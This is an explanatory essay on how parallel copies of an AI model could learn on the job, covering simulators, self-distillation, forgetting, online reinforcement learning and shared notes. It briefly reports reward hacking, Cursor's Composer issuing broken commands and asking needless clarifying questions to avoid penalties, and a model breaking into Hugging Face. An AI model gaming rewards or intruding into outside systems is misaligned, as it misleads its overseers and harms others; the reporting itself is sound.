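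Parts of such jobs do allow quick practice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal test in which a model must find the relevant facts in several documents and use them in a piece of work that meets a detailed brief. Work with an invented citation or other serious factual error scores zero. OpenAI says its new model passes more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A model could learn a lot about preparing a case from tests like this, but the brief doesn't show which argument would have persuaded the judge.

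A firm that wanted to learn this from real verdicts would need a great many of them. If two tactics win a share of about p of their cases and differ by d, then the number of cases the firm needs for each tactic is roughly

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

To distinguish a tactic that wins 53 percent of cases from one that wins 50 percent, a law firm needs about 4,400 cases with each. That gives it an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance. A large company's AI copies might handle that many cases at once, but if a case takes two years to reach a verdict, they must wait two years to learn from it. A difference of 20 points would show up in about 100 cases with each tactic, so large errors are much easier to correct than small ones.

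Sales work gives a model many results to learn from. Each phone call shows within minutes whether the customer will buy, and copies of the model can make thousands of calls a day. The developer can't rerun a call with the same customer under the same conditions, so she tests other approaches on similar customers. With enough customers, the differences between them average out.

The programming tool Cursor already learns from live use in this way. According to Patel, its model handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns which suggested edits programmers accept. This works because the feedback is immediate and every user gives the same kind. A firm that sells three power stations a year doesn't get a stream of results like this, however many copies of a model it runs.

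Other work is repeatable in principle but too small to be worth a training program. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) gives the example of recognising macrophages, a type of immune cell, on slides that one laboratory prepares in its own way. An AI researcher called this a textbook problem and said that training a model for it would be easy. Patel writes that building a separate training program for every small task in every laboratory isn't worthwhile, and that human workers are valuable because they don't need one.

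How strong his objection is depends on how many workplaces share the task. If 300 planning offices used the same software, the replica and training in the earlier example would cost each about $3,500. An office with its own system would pay more than $1 million, enough to employ a planner for many years. Cheaper replicas built by AI would make many more tasks worth simulating, but some local habits will always be cheaper to explain than to simulate.

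Laboratory experiments and physical work are also limited by how long reactions, cell cultures and falling objects take. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but each extra robot costs money and needs a person or machine to reset the objects after each attempt. Suppose a robot task needed 15 rounds of 8,192 attempts, like the mathematics training described earlier, and each attempt took ten minutes including the reset. One robot would need over two years, and a hundred robots would need about eight and a half days. If each experiment took a month, 15 rounds would take more than a year even in a laboratory that could run all 8,192 experiments at once.

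### Learned simulators

A developer who can't write a simulator by hand may be able to train one from records of real work, like the model that predicts the committee's votes. The trained network predicts the next situation from the current one and the learner's action. The learner can practice on it any number of times, and return to the real environment for new records when the predictions become unreliable.

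EfficientZero came a couple of years after AlphaZero and did this with Atari video games. According to Patel, after two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a person who had also played it for two hours. For every step in the real game, it played through dozens of imagined ones. Whether it learned more efficiently than the person therefore depends on whether the imagined steps count. For a job in which real results are scarce and computation is plentiful, the real steps are the ones that matter.

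Patel suggests that language models could do something similar for a particular workplace, a process he calls dreaming. After a period of real work, the model would write practice environments based on what it had seen, rehearse in them at length, and update its weights. In the planning office, it might read a year of minutes, build a simulated committee and present a thousand versions of each report to it overnight. The real committee would then vote on the best version. If this worked, the model could run thousands of simulated rounds, each lasting a few seconds, in the months that one real round now takes. Patel calls the idea speculative because simulating the world is much harder than simulating a game.

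Small errors add up over a long task. If a simulator has a 99 percent chance of getting each step right, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all 100 steps of a task right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. In most practice attempts, the learner would respond at some point to something that wouldn't have happened on the real job.

Training makes this worse because it reinforces whatever scores well, including actions that score well only by mistake. Suppose the office's model writes 1,000 versions of a report that the real committee would like equally. The simulated committee estimates each version's chance of approval with a random error, typically about five percentage points. The largest overestimate among 1,000 versions averages about 3.2 times the typical error, so the top-scoring version will look about 16 points better than it is. Training would then reinforce whatever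 made the simulator overrate it. A phrase that happened to appear in several approved reports might end up in every report, although no councillor cared about it.

The same happens with scoring programs that people write by hand. In interviews with Barber and Denain, developers said this problem, known as reward hacking, was a top concern. One described models that found the answer to a programming task by looking at later versions of the same project. Errors are harder to find in a learned simulator because nobody wrote down its rules. The office would need to compare the simulator's predictions regularly with real votes, which still come only as often as the committee holds them.

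The reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed doubt that practice in simulated worlds can replace practice in the real one. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator and that a learner has to keep correcting its approximations of it. They call synthetic data a big mistake. Wang, Wu and colleagues achieved gains with entirely synthetic computers, which is evidence against the broadest version of that view. But office software is a human invention with written rules, and is much easier to imitate than a jury or a housing market.

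### Practice on live systems

If simulators leave too much out, a developer could let copies practise on real systems instead. Wang, Wu and colleagues warn that an agent exploring real systems may do things nobody intended, and they refer to an incident at OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the development of its most advanced models after one of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic also paused some of its training after incidents with its own models.

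A reset can't undo damage to somebody else's computer, so practice on live systems needs tighter limits than practice on a clone. In an internal trial in the Chrome browser, the Qwen Team and XLANG Lab had their model ask the user to confirm any action with serious consequences. For the planning office, this could mean an officer reading each letter before the model sends it. She would catch many mistakes, but every attempt would have to wait for her.

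## Merging the lessons into one model's weights

When an officer corrects a letter, only the copy that wrote it has her correction in its context window. To give every copy the lesson permanently, the developer has to change the weights they share. The developer can train the shared model on the copies' pooled attempts, average the weights of copies that have trained separately, or train the shared model to write as a copy with a week's experience would.

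### One update from many copies

The standard method is to merge after every round by averaging the changes that the attempts suggest, as described earlier. If copy k made n_k of the round's n attempts and suggests the change g_k, then

new weights = old weights + s × Σ (n_k/n) × g_k

Here s is the step size and Σ means adding up over all copies.

The developer can collect all the attempts in one place, or have each copy's machine calculate its own suggested change, g_k, and send only that. Both methods give the same result, but sending the attempts usually involves far less data. An attempt of 20,000 tokens takes up about 80 kilobytes, while a suggested change to a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, as much as 25 million such attempts. Collecting the attempts is therefore more practical unless the records have to stay where they are.

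Averaging works well when all the copies need the same change. Suppose instead that 70 percent of cases come from Leeds, where the engineers want a traffic count, and 30 percent from Bristol, where they don't. If nothing in a case shows which city it comes from, attempts from the two cities push the weights in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning would produce a model that always includes the count and is right 70 percent of the time. Training on examples of good letters would produce a model that includes the count in a random 70 percent of letters and is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

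One set of weights can hold two cities' conflicting rules if each case names its city. This solves many conflicts between workplaces, but only when somebody has recorded the detail that determines which rule applies. Two officers in Leeds may disagree about how long a letter should be, and a model that isn't told who will read the letter can't satisfy both.

### Averaging copies that trained apart

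In federated averaging, the copies merge less often. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016 so that phones could train a shared model without sending their users' data to a server. Each copy takes many training steps on its own data, and the server then averages the resulting weights:

new weights = Σ (n_k/n) × w_k

Here w_k is copy k's weights after its own training, and n_k is the amount of data it trained on. A copy trained on 3,000 cases counts three times as much as one trained on 1,000.

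This formula gives exactly the pooled update above if each copy takes one plain step before the average. Letting each copy take hundreds of steps first means the copies exchange weights hundreds of times less often, but each copy's weights move towards values that suit its own cases. When the copies' jobs differ, the average can be much worse than the best single set of weights for all the jobs.

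An example with a single weight, w, shows why. Suppose the best value for Leeds is 0 and the best value for Bristol is 10, but straying from the best value does nine times as much harm in Leeds:

total loss = 9 × w² + (w − 10)²

Averaging two copies fully trained on equal amounts of data gives w = 5, where the total loss is 250. The best shared value is w = 1, where the loss is 90. Pooled updates would have reached w = 1, because every step would have reflected the greater harm in Leeds.

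Averaging can also fail when two copies have learned the same skill in different ways. Suppose a tiny network multiplies two weights and the right answer is 4. A copy with weights 2 and 2 is right, and so is a copy with −2 and −2, but their average has weights 0 and 0 and gives 0. Copies that start from the same weights and train separately for only a short time are less likely to diverge this much. If a thousand copies work in different offices, merging them every night is therefore safer than merging them every year.

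### Learning from a long session

Suppose one copy spends a week with the planning team in Leeds. By Friday its context window holds the officers' corrections and the engineers' replies, and it writes better letters than it did on Monday. The developer could train the shared model to predict the whole week's text. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel objects that people get better at a job by keeping the few things that help them do it, not by memorising a transcript of every day.

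On-policy self-distillation is a way to pick out those few things. "On-policy" means that the model trains on its own outputs. The model writes a letter without the week's text. The same model then goes through that letter with the week's text in its context window and calculates the probability of each possible next token at each point. Training changes the weights so that the model without the text (the "student") gives probabilities closer to those of the model with it (the "teacher").

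Let x be the task, c the session's context and y the student's letter. At each position in y, let p(v) be the student's probability for token v, given x and the letter so far. Let q(v) be the teacher's probability for the same token, given x, c and the letter so far. Then

loss = sum over positions in y of Σ p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v))

where Σ now adds up over all possible tokens. This inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Training treats q as fixed and changes only the student. If the student would ask for a traffic count with a probability of 10 percent and the teacher with a probability of 80 percent, the divergence at that point is about 1.15, and it falls to zero as the two come to agree. Without the extra context, p and q would be equal from the start and training would change nothing, so everything the student learns comes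 from what the session added.

This gives much more detailed guidance than a single score. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) describe a model that wrote a program to list all the numbers up to n and was then told, "Don't include n." With this comment in its context, the model gave lower probabilities to the few tokens that had caused the mistake and left the rest almost unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have penalized every token in the program equally.

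The context can be almost anything that helps. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes information the teacher has beforehand, such as a worked example, from feedback on the student's attempt. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the teacher can even be a different model. But the method passes on bad advice as readily as good. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) points out that a larger disagreement between teacher and student doesn't necessarily produce a more useful update. If an officer in Leeds spent the week insisting on an outdated rule, a teacher given that advice would disagree strongly with the student and be wrong. The method also works poorly after the student makes a serious mistake, because the rest of the attempt follows from that mistake and the teacher's feedback on it is of little use. As a possible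 remedy, Patel mentions having the teacher rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards.

### Published results

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) taught a 7-billion-weight model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. They used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles, with questions and answers about them. The table gives the percentage of questions the model then answered correctly. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, require the model to use a fact in a new way.

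| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Imitation of written answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| No training, with the right article supplied each time | 91 | 100 |

Self-distillation came close to the results of a model given the article. It also took about four times as long as imitation and 2.5 times as much computation, because the student has to write an answer to every question during training. Its success also depends on how well the model uses its context. On chemistry questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with imitation, while models with 7 and 14 billion did better by four and seven points, respectively. The trained models sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when they had no text, because the teacher had written that way. Leaving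 the first few tokens out of the training suppressed this.

In Hübotter and colleagues' main experiment, a model with 8 billion weights practised programming problems and received error messages as feedback. Self-distillation raised its score from 27.9 to 48.8 percent. Reinforcement learning with scores alone reached 41.2 percent, and self-distillation matched that with a quarter as many attempts. With self-distillation, the model can also learn from a problem that every copy has failed, because error messages show what went wrong even without a success to reinforce. On very hard problems, repeated guessing needed three times as many attempts to be as likely to find a solution as self-distillation.

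These teachers had a worked example, a passage or an error message in their context. A week's work in a planning office would involve much more text, a lot of it irrelevant, and the results don't show how well the method would work there.

### What the model forgets

A network uses the same weights for many skills. Training on planning letters adjusts any weight where a change improves the letters, including some that the model also uses for arithmetic. The letters contain no arithmetic, so the training doesn't correct changes that make the model worse at it. This loss of earlier skills is called catastrophic forgetting. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it as likely even with small data sets and few training steps.

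How much a model forgets varies widely. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists studies in which scores on a broad knowledge test fell by about 2 percent in one case and about 10 percent in another, and in which some models hardly changed while others lost a great deal. One of these studies concludes that training changes how the model identifies its task rather than erasing the old ability. If so, clearer instructions might recover some of the loss.

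Hübotter and colleagues tested their models on four other tests after the programming practice:

| Training method | Programming | Average of other tests | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 27.9 | 43.5 | 13.7 |
| Imitation of the teacher's successful answers | 42.7 | 41.4 | 8.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.2 | 41.8 | 10.8 |
| Self-distillation | 48.8 | 42.4 | 11.1 |

The model learned the most and forgot the least with self-distillation. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that methods in which a model trains on its own outputs don't suffer from catastrophic forgetting. The average scores support this conclusion, but the creative-writing score still fell by nearly a fifth. A company that uses one model for many jobs would notice such a loss, especially if training for each new job caused another.

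Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training one model on three skills in turn: choosing software tools, answering science questions and reasoning about medical cases. With imitation, performance on each skill dropped as soon as training on the next began. With self-distillation, the model kept the earlier skills while it learned the later ones. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that recent work has claimed nearly seamless learning of this kind. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some loss of earlier abilities remains, and a company would want to add far more than three skills.

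Other studies also found that imitation causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared dozens of models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities for the same gain on the new task. The amount forgotten depended on how far the model's answers had moved from the original model's, again measured by KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage in two model families and traced it to training on the model's own outputs. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers the model already gives occasionally, so a small change is often enough. Imitation can require a larger change, because an expert's letter may contain sentences the model would almost never write.

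This explanation is probably incomplete. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) studied a small model learning to answer science questions and found that reinforcement learning damaged fewer of its existing internal circuits than imitation did, but taught the new task more slowly. A developer who wants to avoid forgetting may therefore need more rounds of training.

Mixing old material in with the new also helps limit forgetting. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on some of its original data along with answers from the unmodified model, which let developers choose which abilities to protect. Developers can also penalise a model for moving away from its original answers. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay* found that the right penalty greatly reduced forgetting while still letting the model learn the new task.

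A developer can also freeze the original weights and train a small added set, called an adapter. Transformer compares this to adding sticky notes to a cookbook, which works for small changes but can't turn it into a motorcycle repair manual. More ambitious designs change the network itself. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Google's Hope, in which some weights change quickly and others slowly. When a model had to learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, learning the second normally ruined its ability in the first, but a version with three learning speeds kept nearly all of that ability. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the approach probably just makes a model forget a little less.

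### Systems that learn from their users

Cursor, the company behind the programming tool mentioned earlier, updates Tab, its model for suggesting edits, several times a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

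0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when the programmer has more than a 25 percent chance of accepting it.

To get fresh attempts, Cursor has to release each new version to its users and watch what they do. This took 1.5 to 2 hours per round when Jain wrote, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions should therefore have stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and nearly all the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

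Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release a new version as often as every five hours. Each round turns billions of tokens of interaction into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new model before release. The method needs large batches because the feedback is noisy. When Cursor compared versions on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent and waiting times fell by 10.3 percent. These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't report how many rounds the gains took, so they show little about how fast Composer learns.

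Cursor has also used self-distillation to train a commercial model, Composer 2.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a long attempt may contain hundreds of calls to software tools, so a single call to a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the final score. During training, Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and uses the model with the hint as the teacher for that one step. Cursor made several other changes at the same time, including using 25 times as many artificial practice tasks, so outsiders can't tell how much the hints contributed.

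### Rewards for the wrong reasons

A model that learns from users also learns from the flaws in their feedback. Because Cursor was discarding attempts with broken commands, Composer sometimes issued one on a task it was likely to fail and so avoided a penalty. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it never wrote. Cursor corrected both problems by changing how it calculated the reward.

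Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulator, because real users want their work done and will complain. But users only complain about failures they notice. The clarifying questions seemed polite, and Cursor found the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code. Similarly, a planning officer might approve short, polite letters because she is busy, and copies that learned from her approval would write shorter and politer letters whether or not the engineers replied. Pooling feedback from a thousand officers removes their individual quirks but keeps any preference they all share.

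### Whether one firm has enough data

Patel points out that every model that has successfully learned from live use so far, such as Tab, had to learn the same thing from a huge number of users. He argues that no system has yet learned different things for different users, because one session may be enough to teach a person but is too little to train a model.

He is right about most firms when the feedback is only yes or no. A planning office would need about 4,400 letters of each kind to tell apart two phrasings whose success rates differ as little as those of the law firm's two tactics. At 2,000 letters a year, that would take more than four years. But a model can learn from a single written reply, such as "we always want a traffic count", provided that training can use the words as well as the result.

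*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lessons can be merged into a model's weights using very little data. The model had to follow a set of rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them and adapted to its defences. It had only 100 scenarios, which arrived one at a time and couldn't be replayed, but the system stored each attempt and reused it for up to 50 updates of a small adapter. Self-distillation raised the model's success rate from 27.2 to 75.2 percent. The best method that learned from scores alone reached 49.0 percent, and a model that only kept earlier examples in its context window scored 24.1 percent.

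The 75.2 percent includes scenarios the model had trained on. On scenarios it hadn't yet seen, it averaged 61.2 percent, still more than twice the starting rate. It lost 4.2 points on earlier scenarios as it learned from later ones, compared with 8.9 for the model that relied on its context.

These results contradict the strongest version of Patel's claim, because 100 attempts from a single deployment were enough for a substantial improvement. They don't contradict a weaker version, because all 100 scenarios tested one narrow skill and a program could check every answer. Fallah and colleagues didn't measure whether the model lost unrelated abilities. A planner handles many kinds of case, some of which her office sees once a year, and the committee seldom explains its votes as clearly as an error message explains a crash. Patel himself expects self-distillation to help with scarce data. Cursor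 says it is looking into versions of Composer for individual organisations, which would be a better test than company-wide feedback or an artificial contest.

### When the data can't be pooled

Three hundred planning offices that each send 2,000 letters a year could collect the 8,800 letters in that example in less than six days, if they let the AI's developer pool their letters. But a firm's contract may forbid this. If a law firm's terms rule out training on its files, for example, the copies that work there can't contribute to the shared weights. Firms with the most sensitive work have the strongest reasons to insist on such terms, so a shared model may learn least about the jobs with the fewest written guides.

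Federated averaging keeps the documents inside the firm, but the weights that leave it contain what the copy learned. Networks can memorise passages and repeat them, so a careful client may also object to sharing the weights.

The firm could instead keep a model of its own. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a possible future in which companies pay for weights that train continually on their own code, documents and messages. It predicts that separate weights would make models more expensive to run, because the company running them couldn't process many customers' requests together. In the earlier example, where 256 conversations shared one set of weights, a step took about 400 microseconds. If each conversation needed its own full set, just reading the weights would take 84 milliseconds, about 200 times as long. With adapters one-hundredth the size of the model, the step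 would take about three times as long as with fully shared weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests even full sets might be worth the money, since a senior engineer costs more than $200,000.

A private model solves the legal problem but loses most of the benefit of parallel practice, because it learns only from the copies inside one firm. Some developers are looking for a compromise. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, Arjun Karanam of the company Trajectory discusses how to learn from interactions without training on customers' data. A developer who notices that copies often misread a certain type of contract might invent contracts of that type for all the copies to practise on. Someone would still have to make sure that the invented contracts revealed nothing about the real ones.

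## Keeping lessons in the context window and in shared notes

A developer who can't pool a firm's files, or doesn't want to retrain a model for every office, can leave the weights unchanged and give the model its lessons as text. The highways engineers' rule about traffic counts then takes effect as soon as someone types it in. This avoids catastrophic forgetting and the cost of running separate weights for each customer. An office can keep the whole record of the work in the context window, or have the model write the useful parts into a file that every copy reads.

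### Three years of work in one window

Suppose a person takes in or thinks 40,000 tokens a day. Over three years that comes to

40,000 × 365 × 3 ≈ 44 million tokens

Companies now offer context windows of one to two million tokens, which would have to be 22 to 44 times as large to hold it.

Memory is the harder problem. For every token it has read, a model stores a set of numbers in each layer, and it looks these up whenever it writes a new token. Engineers call this store the KV cache, short for "keys and values". Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024 with 70 billion weights, stores 2,048 numbers in each of its 80 layers. At two bytes a number, this gives the 320 kilobytes a token that Patel uses in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Three years of experience would then need

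44 million × 320 kilobytes ≈ 14 terabytes

The cache takes up 14 terabytes, a hundred times as much as the model's 140 gigabytes of weights. That is roughly all the fast memory in one of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which has 72 chips. Without some shortcut, the chips must also read the entire cache for every new token. At about 8 terabytes a second per chip, each read takes 24 milliseconds, so the whole rack would produce around 40 tokens a second for a single copy of the model.

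Pooling experience across copies makes this far worse, because a thousand copies together produce 40 million tokens of it a day. A copy that kept all of it in its context window would need nearly one more rack every day.

The figure of 40,000 tokens may also be too low. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks another 60,000 at work, and rounds the total up to 100,000. At that rate, three years would take about 34 terabytes. Text might be enough to record a planner's letters, but hardly her work on site drawings. If the record consisted of screenshots, at two a second and 250 tokens each, a million tokens would last about half an hour, and three working years (6,000 hours) would take 11 billion tokens and 3.5 petabytes.

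### What compression and newer designs change

Developers can reduce these figures. With sparse attention, the model reads only a selected part of the cache for each new token, which saves reading time but not necessarily storage. Cache compaction replaces the stored numbers with a smaller set. A hundredfold reduction would bring the 14 terabytes down to 140 gigabytes, the size of Llama's weights.

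The company Magic claimed in 2024 to have gone much further. In an announcement quoted by Willison, Magic said that a 100-million-token cache for the largest Llama 3.1 model would take up 638 Nvidia H100 chips per user, and that its own design needs a small fraction of one chip. This is a vendor's claim about memory, and it doesn't show how well the model used what it had stored.

The context windows that customers can buy have grown more slowly. Epoch AI reported that they were growing thirtyfold a year, at a time when Gemini 2.5 Pro had a one-million-token window. At that rate, windows would have reached 44 million tokens in little more than a year, but most are still close to one million, partly because of cost. Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but decided not to release it because it was too expensive to run.

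A model may also use a long window badly. Lockwood's *Long context* quotes a Chroma Research report that found 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as their input grew. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that such losses can occur when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then runs it on long ones. If so, training on longer tasks should help, but each practice attempt would also take longer.

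Patel's more basic objection is that an ever-growing record isn't learning. Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and its weights hold about 0.075 bits for each of them. The cache for text in its context window holds 35 million times as much per token. He argues that squeezing experience into a small space forces a learner to find general patterns, and points to people who can recall tables of random numbers years later but struggle with abstractions and metaphors. The comparison with people is loose, because a model keeps the general patterns in its weights whatever is in its window. His point about cost is stronger, because a record that grows with every user's work soon becomes too expensive to keep.

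Text can also be compressed, though choosing what to keep is difficult. If a copy reduced each day's 40,000 tokens to 400 tokens of notes, three years of notes would fit into 440,000 tokens, less than half of a million-token window.

### How a model writes notes

Most methods for writing notes repeat a loop with three steps. The model attempts a task, using the notes so far. It then reflects on the attempt, usually with some feedback, and writes down what went right or wrong. Finally, a model acting as editor uses this reflection to change the notes:

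new notes = update(old notes, reflection on the attempt)

In the planning office, a copy might write to the engineers, who reply asking for a traffic count. The copy would conclude that it should have included one, and the editor would add a rule to the file saying to include a traffic count when writing to the engineers. The next copy to open the file would have the rule, even if it started work a minute later.

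*Combee* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses two such methods, ACE and GEPA. ACE keeps a playbook of short entries. One entry, from a test on financial calculations, gives the annuity formula to use when payments fall at the start of each period. The editor adds only what the playbook lacks, and each entry has a count of how often it has helped or harmed. GEPA revises the model's standing instructions as a whole. It keeps several versions, changes them based on the reflections, and selects those that score best.

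Both methods normally learn from one attempt or a few at a time. With a thousand copies working, the editor would have to handle a thousand reflections.

### What merging a hundred reflections costs

Li and colleagues measured what happens when the editor merges many reflections at once, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and a set of financial calculations called Formula. The model answered 64.0 percent correctly without notes and 87.0 percent with an ACE playbook built from one reflection at a time. When the editor merged 100 reflections at once, the playbook shrank from 264 entries to 21 and accuracy fell to 72.5 percent, so the model lost nearly two thirds of the improvement.

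The short playbook had lost the most useful entries. The long one had 19 entries that had helped at least three times, including one that had helped 16 times, while no entry in the short one had helped more than twice. General reminders had replaced advice about particular formulas. On FiNER, a test of labelling figures in financial documents, merging in large batches cut the playbook from 246 entries to 11 and lowered accuracy from 76.0 to 70.6 percent.

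The number of entries suggests that the loss occurred because the editor didn't write proportionally more when it had more to read. Formula has 250 practice questions. If the editor went through them once, it wrote about one entry per question when it worked one at a time. In batches of 100, it needed three calls and wrote about seven entries in each, so a call covered up to a hundred times as many questions but produced only about seven times as many entries. Lack of space doesn't explain the loss, since the reflections all fitted into the model's context window. Poor instructions don't explain it either, since the researchers had already told the editor to be specific.

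Small batches aren't always harmful. AppWorld tests whether an agent can complete tasks that involve several apps. The researchers used 90 of its tasks for practice. The score is the average of two completion rates.

| Method | Reflections per batch | Length of notes (tokens) | Learning time (minutes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | – | – | 0 | 53.3 |
| ACE | 1 | 1,578 | 86 | 58.1 |
| ACE | 5 | 4,697 | 30 | 63.7 |
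| ACE | 10 | 2,329 | 19 | 65.4 |
| ACE | 20 | 954 | 10 | 58.1 |
| ACE | 40 | 526 | 5 | 55.7 |
| Combee | 40 | 6,887 | 7 | 65.8 |

Batches of ten produced better notes than single reflections in less than a quarter of the time, possibly because an editor that sees ten attempts together can tell a recurring problem from a one-off, much as averaging reduces noise when training a model's weights. But batches of five and ten did worse than single reflections on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line.

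### Why merging in stages helps

Combee divides n reflections into about √n groups, so 100 reflections become ten groups of ten. Ten editors work at the same time, each turning one group into proposed entries, and a final editor combines their proposals. No editor has to handle a hundred reflections at once, and the process takes two steps instead of a hundred done one after another. The final editor's job is also easier because it receives finished entries that it can keep unchanged.

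Combee also puts each reflection into the pool twice and shuffles the pool before forming the groups. Some lessons emerge only when two reflections are in the same group, and the second copy gives them another chance to be grouped together. On Formula, this raised accuracy from 80.3 to 85.7 percent with GEPA and from 82.5 to 85.5 percent with ACE. Adding a third or fourth copy did not raise it further.

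Working in stages isn't enough by itself. The researchers also tried summarising every reflection, then summarising the summaries, before the editor saw them. With GEPA, this scored 65.0 percent on Formula, one percentage point higher than using no notes. The first summary had already removed the details that made the reflections useful. Combee instead keeps each reflection whole until an editor has turned it into an entry.

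To choose the batch size B, Combee times a few trial batches and fits a curve for the duration of one pass through the practice tasks:

T = A × B^(−α)

A and α are constants that describe the curve. Combee stops enlarging the batch when adding one more reflection would save less than a set amount of time. This is similar to the critical batch size in weight training. The rule measures only time and can't detect a fall in the quality of the notes, so Combee uses a cautious threshold to guard against one.

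Combee's largest speed-ups are over processing reflections one at a time. On AppWorld, it took seven minutes instead of 86, but ordinary batches of ten took 19 minutes and scored almost as well. On Formula with GEPA, it took 459 seconds on average, compared with 862 for ordinary batches of 25, with the same accuracy. On Terminal-Bench, it was more than 17 times as fast as processing reflections one at a time. It scored 35.6 percent, compared with 37.9 percent for the one-at-a-time method and 32.2 percent without notes. Chance could easily account for these differences, since the scores correspond to 31, 33 and 28 successes in 87 attempts (29 tasks, three runs each).

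Li and colleagues acknowledge that a rare lesson can still get lost between stages. The method can also produce contradictory rules. If reflections from Leeds and Bristol land in different groups, one editor may propose always sending a traffic count and another may propose never sending one. The final editor then sees both rules but not the cases behind them. An editor who saw both cities' reflections in one group could have written a rule for each city. Nobody has yet tested the method on thousands of attempts a day, the scale it's meant for.

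### Whether one agent's notes help another

Copies of one model should be able to use each other's notes, since they read them the same way. It's less clear that a different model could use them, which matters to an office that changes supplier or replaces its model every few months.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this with a note-keeping system that their company sells. Two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, played a bank's customer-service agent in 97 tasks with simulated customers. Both could search about 700 policy documents throughout. Each model attempted every task four times. After a failure, it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". In a second experiment, each model worked from the other's finished notes and couldn't add to them. The table gives the percentage of attempts that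 succeeded.

| Model | No notes | Building its own notes | With the other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 17.0 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | 39.7 | 31.4 |

Each model's notes helped the other, even those written by the weaker model. The averages in the middle column include first attempts, when a model had no notes on the task yet. By its fourth attempt, Mistral Large was solving 24 percent of the tasks with its own notes, still less than with Sonnet's. When Mistral learned only whether it had succeeded, and not what the correct actions were, it averaged 10.3 percent.

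However, the models were reading notes about the same tasks they then had to do, and the notes helped little with other tasks. The models went through all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so by the later tasks they had notes from most of the others. Yet their first attempts were no better than attempts without notes, apart from differences small enough to be chance. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. A bank clerk's cases overlap more, but the experiment didn't measure how much that overlap would help. Each condition also ran only once, and the feedback was always correct, which can't be guaranteed in an office.

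Cai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *FLEX*, tested whether an agent's notes from practice help it solve new problems. Their system keeps one collection of lessons from successes and another of warnings from failures, and sorts both into general principles, methods and examples. With its own notes from practice on 49 older problems from an American mathematics competition, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 63.3 percent of the 2025 problems, compared with 50.0 percent for the same agent without notes. With notes written by DeepSeek-V3.1, it solved 66.7 percent, a difference of only one problem out of 30 from the result with its own notes.

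The pattern was similar on a 100-question chemistry test, where the models had to work out which ingredients could produce a given molecule. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 percent without notes, 18 percent with its own notes and 23 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But GPT-5 gained less from Claude's notes than from its own.

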